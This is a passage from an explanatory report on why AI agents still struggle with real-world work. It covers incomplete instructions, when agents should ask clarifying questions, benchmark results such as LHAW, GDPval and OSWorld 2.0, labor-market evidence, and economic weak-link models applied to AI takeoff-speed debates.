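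Removing these tasks makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that a skill most jobs require goes untested. The Remote Labor Index also has complete briefs, so missing instructions explain little of the 2.5% score from 2025. Incomplete instructions would be an additional obstacle in ordinary work.

### Guesses and the price of a question

Suppose a client has five unstated requirements, the agent guesses each one correctly with a probability of 80%, and the guesses are independent. The chance of meeting all five is

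0.8^5 = 0.33

An agent that is right four times out of five on each point will therefore disappoint two clients out of three. To satisfy four clients out of five, it would have to guess each requirement correctly about 96% of the time. Errors compound in the same way over a long sequence of steps, but deliberation can reduce those by making an agent more careful at each step. It helps less with a client's taste, because a guess about that can only be as good as the clues the client has given.

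Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured the effect by deleting details from tasks that agents could already do. In one set, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when no details were missing. It solved 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two, close to the 36.6% expected if each deletion lowered success independently (0.605 × 0.605). Other models lost less from the second deletion than independence would predict. GPT-5.2 solved 44.7% with one detail missing and 40.3% with two, compared with an expected 20%. Guesses about the same task may not be independent, since an agent that can work out one missing detail from the context can often work out another. The overall level of these scores means little, because Pu and colleagues chose half of the tasks in the set because agents had consistently failed them without the missing information.

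An agent can also ask. Let q be the chance that its guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. If the client's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose a designer is 80% sure a client wants a shower rather than a bathtub, and redrawing after a wrong guess would cost $100. Guessing then costs $20 on average, so a question that costs $5 in time and delay is worth asking. If the designer were 98% sure, guessing would cost only $2 on average, less than asking. According to Pu and colleagues, a question also interrupts the client and holds up the work, and too many questions erode the client's confidence in the agent.

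When a client will accept the work only if every requirement is met, each answer the client gives about a requirement raises the chance of success more than the one before. In the example with five requirements, the first answer raises it from 33% to 41%, and the fifth from 80% to 100%. An agent that asks about one requirement and guesses the other four therefore gains little.

### The same facts, one message at a time

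People often give instructions in pieces, adding details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a model that eventually receives everything it needs.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 complete instructions from existing tests in six areas, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each one into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three.

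Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model under test could answer, ask a question or wait. The conversation ended when it gave the right answer or when the pieces ran out, so an early wrong answer did not by itself count as a failure. Fifteen models each had ten of these conversations per instruction.

On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several messages than when they got it all at once. The drop is relative, so a score of 90 would become about 55. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score. Splitting the instructions therefore lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading them over several messages.

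Laban and colleagues then separated lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile), and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs (the 10th percentile). Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but their success in a given conversation depended much more on luck.

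The two models that the study classes as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest:

| Model | Database queries, whole instruction | Database queries, in pieces | Share of score kept, all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1 | 31.5 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.0 | 46.0 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6 | 42.3 | 58% |

Models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too early, and keep building on it even after new facts contradicted it. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this because their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions. The pattern resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely.

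Simple remedies only partly helped. On four of the task types, GPT-4o averaged 59% when it received the instruction in pieces and 93% when it received it whole. Repeating all earlier facts in every message raised the 59% to 65%, and a full summary at the end raised it to 77%. When a conversation goes wrong, users will often do better to start a new one and put everything into the first message.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and report a method that considerably reduces the drop. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since the original experiment also found that the models kept most of their ability.

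Models may do worse in real conversations than in the simulated ones, which always supplied every fact by the end. They may also do better, because few people reveal a problem one sentence at a time. In a smaller test, however, two messages were enough to cause the drop. The drop did not appear in translation, where a model can finish each new passage without revising the earlier ones. All fifteen models date from spring 2025 or before, so the 39% figure does not describe models from late 2026.

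### Professional tasks with shorter prompts

A few months later, a test of office work seemed to show that AI was close to professional level. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

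The large gap between the GDPval results and the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the instructions, which are complete in both tests. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects call for 3D models, animations and other visual work.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with less detailed instructions. The researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. The test covered one model on an early version of the tasks. It also didn't separate missing details that an agent can find by searching the files, such as a number in a spreadsheet, from those it can't, such as the format the client has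 in mind.

By February 2026, the top GDPval score had risen to 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, which tests work in banking, consulting and law. They concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. All three tests give the agent one fixed prompt and collect one set of results, without the discussion in which a client and a worker settle what the job is. APEX-Agents is somewhat more realistic because it mixes irrelevant files with the relevant ones.

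Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Their caution was still justified in November, when Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Requests the length of a chat message

Senior SWE-Bench, released in July 2026, tests AI agents on incomplete requests. Snorkel AI built it with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 programming tasks have instructions that read like messages to a colleague, with a median length 31% of the median in SWE-Bench Pro. One bug report describes a growing database backlog, mentions when it seems to start and asks the agent to find the cause. The report is 549 characters long, compared with 5,888 for a sample SWE-Bench Pro instruction for a different task.

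Short instructions again make it hard to grade agents fairly. Ehrenberg's team allows tests for three things: behavior that the request describes, established practices in the existing code that affect how it works, and good practice that has no defensible alternative. Tests may fail an agent for letting a single request return 20 million records, even if nobody mentioned a limit, but not for calling a folder "stages" when the original programmer called it "steps". For new features, a second agent follows an expert's recipe to write tests that fit each solution, so the instructions don't have to specify the design.

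Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's latest published results, where 39.3% of its attempts work correctly and meet the standards for code quality and fit with the surrounding project. It scores 61.8% on correct function alone, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 62.1%. Many of the failures seem to result from missing information. In July, no agent had fully solved about half of the tasks, but when the team added substantial hints, at least one agent solved all but about five. The hints also gave guidance on solving the tasks, so they made up for missing skill as well as missing requirements.

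### Agents that may ask

When only the client has the missing information, the obvious remedy is to ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works in *Ambig-SWE*, using 500 real software problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a vague summary and gave the original to a simulated user. The agents almost never asked questions unless instructed to in the prompt.

When the prompt required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full information, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. Most models were poor at judging whether a question was necessary. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 were the exceptions, telling complete reports from vague ones with 89% and 84% accuracy.

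Pu and colleagues found a similar recovery when they let newer agents put questions to a simulated user. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | One detail missing | One missing, may ask | Two missing | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

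None of the three got back to the 100% they had scored on complete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than it needed to, and the Gemini models asked too few. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out entirely sometimes made them notice the gap.

These simulated users answer at once and never lose patience, so the studies leave out most of the cost c. Counting how often an agent asks is also a poor measure, because an agent could score well by always asking. HiL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), therefore penalizes needless questions as well as missed ones.

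Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask for clarification. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about software tasks, favoring relevant ones that a user could answer. The model did as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The study also found that additional questions often stopped helping or made results worse. *CLEAT* (October 2026) reported that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases.

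### Requirements nobody thinks to mention

Being able to ask questions helps an agent only if it suspects that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examined this by making 48 tasks vague or incomplete in different ways. It paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four scaffolds, in 20,160 total runs.

When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57 percentage points, though some runs counted as unfinished because the agent had sensibly stopped to ask. When the instructions didn't make clear which files or sources to use, agents used many more tokens, probably on searching. When restrictions were unclear or missing, task completion fell only slightly, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points.

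To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations in place. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish a job without noticing that it was never told about a restriction. Holding agents to rules nobody told them is a little harsh, and the 73 points partly reflect that choice, but a client may judge an agent just as harshly for opening confidential files.

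Sometimes the client doesn't know about the requirement either. In a case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client named Anna moved out of her condominium in August 2024 and asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly replied that she would meet this condition on either date.

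It did not mention that the condition has a deadline. For a sale in August 2027, the five-year period starts in August 2022, exactly two years before she moved out. If the sale happens after August 2027, she could lose the exclusion. Anthropic's Opus identified the deadline in all five of its attempts, while OpenAI's Astra identified it in none of its five.

Anna's question was clear, and asking her for more detail would not have revealed a deadline she had never heard of. Astra also knew the two-year rule and had applied it to both of her dates. More deliberation might have helped, unlike in the case of the unopened settings file, because Astra could have worked out the deadline from facts it already had. But it would have had to consider both Anna's question and what could go wrong with the sale.

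Opus made a different kind of mistake in the same test. It told a separating couple that they were not legally married and based its retirement advice on that assumption, which Surge AI says the model had not verified. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, across the 50 assignments, which contain 1,789 files. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so a model with a low pass rate may still do much of the work correctly. Surge AI and Snorkel AI both sell training data to AI developers, which gives them a commercial interest in showing where models fall short. Cognition has a different product, the coding agent Devin, but its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also lists inferring what users intend and respecting unstated constraints among the things that models still struggle with.

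In another of the tax assignments, the client runs a company that services industrial silos and believes it operates only in Alabama. The company's dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe taxes in all of them. If an agent asked about other states, the client would confidently give the wrong answer, so the agent has to read the log.

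## What the cases share, where they differ, and rival explanations

More deliberation clearly helped with errors that accumulate. Its effects on missing knowledge and poor checking were mixed, and it did little about limited memory and incomplete instructions:

| Obstacle | What more deliberation did | What else eased it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | Eased it: fewer slips per step and less influence from earlier mistakes | Larger models, voting, catching and repairing slips | Strong for simple steps, moderate for real work |
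| Missing knowledge | Helped models recall stored facts, but could not supply new ones and often led to more false answers | Search tools, access to files, people who know the workplace | Strong for public facts, weak for unwritten knowledge |
| Poor checking | Eased it for text, numbers and code, with little sign of help for visual work | Tests, proof checkers, written lists of faults, a second agent as critic, human review | Strong where an exact check exists, moderate elsewhere |
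| Limited memory | Left it, or made it worse by filling the context window | Larger windows, subagents, fixed procedures, reminders | Weak: a few shops, with several changes at once |
| Incomplete instructions | Mostly left it: reasoning models did no better when facts arrived in pieces | Asking the client, training in when to ask, putting everything in one message | Moderate: controlled tests, but with simulated users |

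An agent that misreads an invoice total already has the information it needs to get the total right, so more careful reasoning can help. In the other four cases the agent often lacks a piece of information: a price, a sign that the file is broken, a rule it wrote last month, or the client's wishes. Most of the remedies in the third column supply that information from outside. Patel would add that a person who learns something like this once usually remembers it.

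The division has exceptions. Astra had all the facts it needed to warn Anna about her tax deadline, and agents sometimes overlook plainly visible faults.

### How the obstacles interact

A single task can involve all five obstacles. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gave agents 108 long computer tasks. One is to file an expense claim on an old web portal. The rules are in a PDF, and the amounts are spread over receipts, emails and bank records. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency.

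Suppose the agent copies one amount wrongly. Comparing it with the bank record would expose the error, but if the agent skips this check, the wrong amount goes into the total. Much later, the agent may notice that two figures disagree. By then the receipt may have dropped out of its context window, so it cannot easily tell whether it or the client made the mistake. It may then guess, or ask the client a confusing question. Checking the amount when it was copied would have prevented both the memory problem and the communication problem that followed.

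The agents in the study seldom made such repairs, and error recovery and fixes took up less than 7% of each model's activity. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% when partial work counted. Raising the step limit did not necessarily help. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the difficulty comes from length alone. Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of the tasks on the older version of the test, where agents needed about 30 steps. On the new version it averaged about 190 steps when it took one action at a time. If every step carried the same small risk of a fatal error, its success rate should have fallen to

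0.835^(190/30) = 0.32

It actually completed 18.5% in that setup. Accumulating errors could therefore explain most of the drop. The rest would come from whatever makes each step of the new tasks harder, such as contradictory records and messages that arrive midway. The estimate is crude because it uses a general average of 30 steps from the older test and treats steps as independent, which they are not.

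Task length also mattered more here than on the freelance projects, where success rates did not fall as tasks took people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. One likely reason is that XLANG Lab chose tasks whose steps depend on one another across several applications.

### Reasoning as the root cause

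The most optimistic account holds that weak reasoning caused most of the trouble, and that training models to deliberate improved much more than their reasoning. A model rewarded only for a correct final answer has to make a plan, notice when it is failing and try something else, and those habits are useful in any job. DeepSeek's model learned from such rewards to recheck its work without being shown examples, and in the Qwen3 reasoning models, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely.

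The timing fits too. METR's time horizons began to grow faster at about the time reasoning models arrived, and their doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four. Benjamin Todd recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that nobody could be sure in early 2025 that this faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and most of those turned out too slow. Most participants in a forecasting panel he joined expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

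The effort comparisons do not refute this account, because they varied how long a trained model thinks, while the account is about what the model learned in training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, and the few results of that kind are mixed. The Qwen3 experiments favor the account, but DeepSeek-R1 was only slightly better than its non-reasoning predecessor at software engineering.

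If reasoning underlies other abilities, a model that reasons better should be better at nearly everything, and a large gain in mathematics should soon be followed by better performance in paid work. Neither rival explanation predicts this, but the evidence supports it only weakly. Claude Fable 5.2 led both Epoch AI's general index and the freelance projects, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was smaller on those projects than in advanced mathematics, where it was clear.

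The OSWorld 2.0 results also fit an explanation based on many complementary skills more easily than one based on a single root cause, since two leading models had opposite strengths. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 on tasks that need visual precision, against 43.9 for Opus 4.7. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, Opus 4.7 led by 52.0 to 43.1. That second difference could be luck because there were only six such tasks, but the visual comparison covered 45.

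The faster growth of time horizons is also hard to attribute to deliberation alone, because in the same period developers trained models to use tools, built better scaffolds and spent far more on reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have helped agents plan and recover from mistakes.

### Barnett's forecast about cheap answers

In an early-2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett focused on the training signal. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a quick, dependable score for each. He therefore expected reasoning models to excel at tasks where the model's original training text contains plenty of relevant material and a program or another model can easily check a solution. Mathematics and standard programming puzzles meet both conditions. He thought legal writing, theoretical research and financial modeling might also qualify, because good work in those fields can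 be easy to recognize even without a formal test.

Barnett thinks most valuable work fails at least one of the conditions. For example, anyone can find instructions for video-editing software online, but nobody has fully written down how a professional judges each cut. An AI cannot easily learn this by trial and error either, because having an expert judge every attempt is slow and expensive.

Barnett made one forecast precise enough to score, a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI could take an arbitrary mathematical statement and prove or disprove it within 30 days, with a higher average accuracy than any individual mathematician. Nobody has run exactly that contest, but the record strongly suggests that AI met this standard more than a year before the deadline. By Todd's account, AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. In the same month it seems to have solved a Millennium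 Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Few others expected this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. One outcome cannot show that Barnett's 60% was the right probability, and in hindsight it looks too cautious, but it was much closer to what happened than most forecasts were.

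The forecast about computer control is harder to score because it has no date or threshold. Barnett expected reliable computer-control agents to arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models, and imagined AI that outdid the best humans in logic while struggling to operate office software. On short tasks, this lag hardly appeared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the scores at the start and end of that year:

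| Test | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Percentages on two different tests are not a common unit, but nothing here suggests that simple computer control was progressing more slowly than mathematics.

Longer computer work did lag. In June 2026, when models were already strong at research mathematics, the best agent still left almost four out of five OSWorld 2.0 tasks unfinished. But the reasons differed somewhat from what Barnett had imagined. XLANG Lab found that agents could handle menus, buttons and code well enough, but failed because they dropped constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked and skipped final checks.

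It is unclear how far the lag had closed by the autumn. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross interprets the 73% as the share of tasks an agent can finish without help, but it may include partial credit. The best June score was 54.8% with partial credit and 20.6% without, and a rise to 73% in two months would be far more surprising from 20.6% than from 54.8%. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra includes partial credit.

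Other near-term predictions in Barnett's article have held up better. Barnett predicted that AI would not fully replace human knowledge workers or automate AI research from start to finish within a few years, and by late 2026 it had done neither.

### Checks that somebody can build

Barnett's reasoning is consistent with the surprising results on short computer tasks, and may explain them. OSWorld tasks come with programs that inspect the final state of the computer, so a developer can build similar tasks and let a model practice on them. Computer control looked hard to verify in early 2025, but it became much easier once people had written the checks. OSWorld 2.0 extends the approach to long tasks. It scores each one at about 27 checkpoints, and AI judges contribute only 11.5% of the total score.

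If this explanation is right, an ability should improve quickly soon after someone builds a good verifier for it, even if general reasoning has hardly changed, and should lag where nobody has built one. Training agents to ask better questions fits this prediction, because a simulated client gives feedback that is immediate and easy to obtain. So does the contrast between the economics checkers, which worked from a written list of faults, and the automated judge that overrated freelance designs.

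Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the two agent-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected, a small sample. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, so progress on other work can be slow to show up.

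The training signal explains some of the five obstacles better than others. Practice can teach a model to look for a new client's price list, but not what the list contains. The explanation fits memory over months better, although the evidence there is thin. Barnett's example is a robot arm that needs several minutes for each attempt, so training gets very few signals. The problem is worse in a simulated shop that reports one bank balance after a year, because hundreds of decisions have to be judged from a single number.

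### Organizations and slow adoption

Another explanation places the limit outside the model. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that even a transformative invention changes the economy only as people build products around it and organizations rearrange their work. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades".

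They have kept this position as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. With Bommasani, the two now write that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Regulation, professional norms and inertia can slow other work in the same way.

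This cannot explain the failures of 2025. The Remote Labor Index involved no manager to persuade and no liability to settle, yet evaluators rejected nearly everything the agents produced. Epoch AI was willing to employ an agent and would have benefited from one that worked, but Hong found in November 2026 that no model met its standard. Developers had also been trying to automate work. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, criticize the industry for putting too much effort into automating human labor and too little into tools that make people more capable.

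Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology concerns what happens after an agent can do the work. In a heading of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers won over by GPT-5's disappointing release might have misunderstood the thesis.

The two questions are connected, however. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside reading of the essay, stresses that many products improve only through feedback from real use. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, once crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, the kind of fault that field trials reveal. If agents improve in the same way, cautious employers slow both their use and their improvement. Slow adoption would then be part of the reason agents are weak, though developers can replace some of this feedback with practice environments.

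### Revenue, hiring and what they can show

The adoption view alone predicts a widening gap between what agents can do and what changes in the economy. The evidence from 2026 supports part of this prediction.

Spending on AI did not take decades to grow. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd also agrees with most forecasters, who expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can spend heavily on an assistant without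 replacing anyone.

Surveys show a similar gap between plans and results. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite two McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change.

But hiring may already be responding to agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combines 34.8 million US job advertisements with usage records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. It counts use as agentic when a model's response ends with a tool call. The agentic share of tokens rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026.

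The researchers had no direct record of which companies used agents, so they inferred exposure from share prices. They counted a company as more exposed if its shares tended to do better, after adjusting for the overall market, in weeks when agentic use grew quickly. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. After Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.73%. Before the release, exposure had shown no significant relation to postings.

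This response is faster than one would expect if organizations needed decades to react at all. It is also small, and the method does not rule out other causes. Investors may favor a company during an AI boom for reasons that also affect its hiring. The largest effect by industry, 7.50%, was in health, which is not an obvious place for software agents to replace people first. Advertised wages did not fall. The study compares companies with one another, so it does not show how many jobs agents removed in total.

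The drop in postings was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the five obstacles. An agent that needs someone to supply background, check its output and interpret the client can take over some of a junior employee's tasks, but it adds to the demands on whoever supervises it. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports a similar split at companies that adopted AI, where senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. Capable agents existed for only the last part of those five years, so they cannot fully explain the split.

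### Video editing as a test case

Barnett's example of video editing would help distinguish the three explanations. If weak reasoning is the main obstacle, agents should get better at editing as they get better at mathematics. If the main obstacle is the lack of a training signal, editing should lag until someone develops a cheap way to score edits that matches professionals' judgments, and then improve quickly. If the main obstacle is adoption, clients would accept AI-edited videos in blind comparisons, but studios would still keep their human editors for years because of contracts, liability or habit.

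Video is one of the largest categories on the Remote Labor Index, so the unexplained jump between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 matters to this dispute. Adoption cannot have caused it, since evaluators judge the work directly. The gain may have come from better general reasoning or from a new way to score visual work during training, so either of the other two explanations could be right.

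## Complementary skills: gradual progress or a sudden jump

A client accepts a freelance video only if the AI agent has followed the brief, handled the editing software, judged the cuts well and noticed its own mistakes. These skills are complementary, meaning that each makes the others more valuable and a shortage of one limits what the rest can achieve. Economists have studied such dependence for decades, mostly to explain why some firms and countries produce so much more than others. Their formulas may also help explain why much better reasoning changed so little in 2025. People who accept the formulas still disagree about what happens as the other skills catch up.

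### The O-ring formula

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because the cold at launch made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) to introduce a formula for work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product.

Suppose a product requires n tasks. Kremer measures the quality of each, q, by the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after someone has done that task. Leaving aside equipment and the size of the firm, output is proportional to

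q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A q of 0.95 can describe either a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5%. The first case fits the freelance projects, where evaluators accept or reject the whole result. The second is closer to a company whose staff can sell or repair an imperfect draft.

The formula resembles the one for errors over many steps, but its factors are different skills rather than repetitions of the same step. An agent can carry out every step reliably and still be very weak in one skill, such as guessing what the client wants.

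If a project depends equally on reasoning, knowledge, checking, memory and interpreting instructions, an agent that scores 0.6 on each has an output of 0.6^5, or 0.08. Improving reasoning to 0.95 raises output only to 0.12. Raising the other four skills to 0.9, one after another, then gives 0.18, 0.28, 0.42 and 0.62. Each of these improvements multiplies output by 1.5, but the first adds 0.06 and the last adds 0.21.

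The value of better reasoning therefore depends on the other four skills. An extra 0.1 of reasoning adds 0.013 when the others are at 0.6, and 0.066 when they are at 0.9. Kremer used the same property to explain why excellent workers tend to end up in the same firms, since a firm with excellent workers gains the most from hiring another. Similarly, an AI developer gains more from repairing a weak skill when the rest of the system is stronger.

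Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. This assumption fits AI less well, because an agent with a proof checker can fail a thousand times and still deliver a valid proof. The O-ring formula should therefore fit mathematics worse than interior design, where there is no easy way to discard bad attempts.

### Weak links and substitution

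The product is one case of a more general formula. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones used complementary inputs to help explain why some countries are 50 times as rich as others. Trouble at any point in a production chain, such as an unreliable power supply, reduces what all the other inputs can produce. With equal weights, the standard formula for such a chain is

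output = [(q₁^ρ + q₂^ρ + … + qₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is very large, output approaches the plain average, and a strong skill fully compensates for a weak one. As σ approaches 1, output approaches the nth root of Kremer's product, which ranks agents as the product does. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the term "weak links" for values below 1. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the level of the weakest input.

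Here is the same sequence of improvements at three values of σ:

| Skills improved so far | Weakest skill only (σ near 0) | σ = 0.5 | Plain average (σ very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning, to 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| One more, to 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two more | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Three more | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

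If only the weakest skill counts, the first four improvements change nothing and the fifth brings the entire gain. An observer who saw only the output would conclude that the developers had achieved nothing for years and then made a breakthrough. At σ = 0.5, which is still well within the weak-link range, each improvement raises output as it happens.

### The case for gradual progress

The best-known argument that AI will become more useful gradually is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI begins to transform the world. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the common-sense version of the argument, that anyone who can build something impressive today could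 probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Christiano argued that AI applications had historically depended little on any single insight, and he doubted that some secret ingredient would suddenly make a system capable of everything. Because developers want useful systems, they would work early on any missing ability that held everything else back, even if the resulting system were slower or more expensive. He also expected people's role in a process to shrink gradually. By the time AI works without them, they will be adding only a little to its output, so removing them will not greatly improve speed or quality.

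*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that technologies with many parts usually improve smoothly because a fairly good version works without some of them. For example, early guns did more damage than crossbows and were easier to use, but they fired more slowly and much less accurately. Each later invention removed part of this disadvantage. Progress jumps when a technology cannot work until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons, or when so few people are working on it that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did.

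The variety of work is another reason. The research group AI Impacts pointed out in 2018, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that people differ in skill and that the gap between people and machines varies from task to task. An agent may therefore be able to clean up a voice recording long before it can design a bathroom, so no single date marks when it can replace people.

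### The last gear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for sudden change a decade before Christiano's essay. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA but do not build rockets. He treats this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

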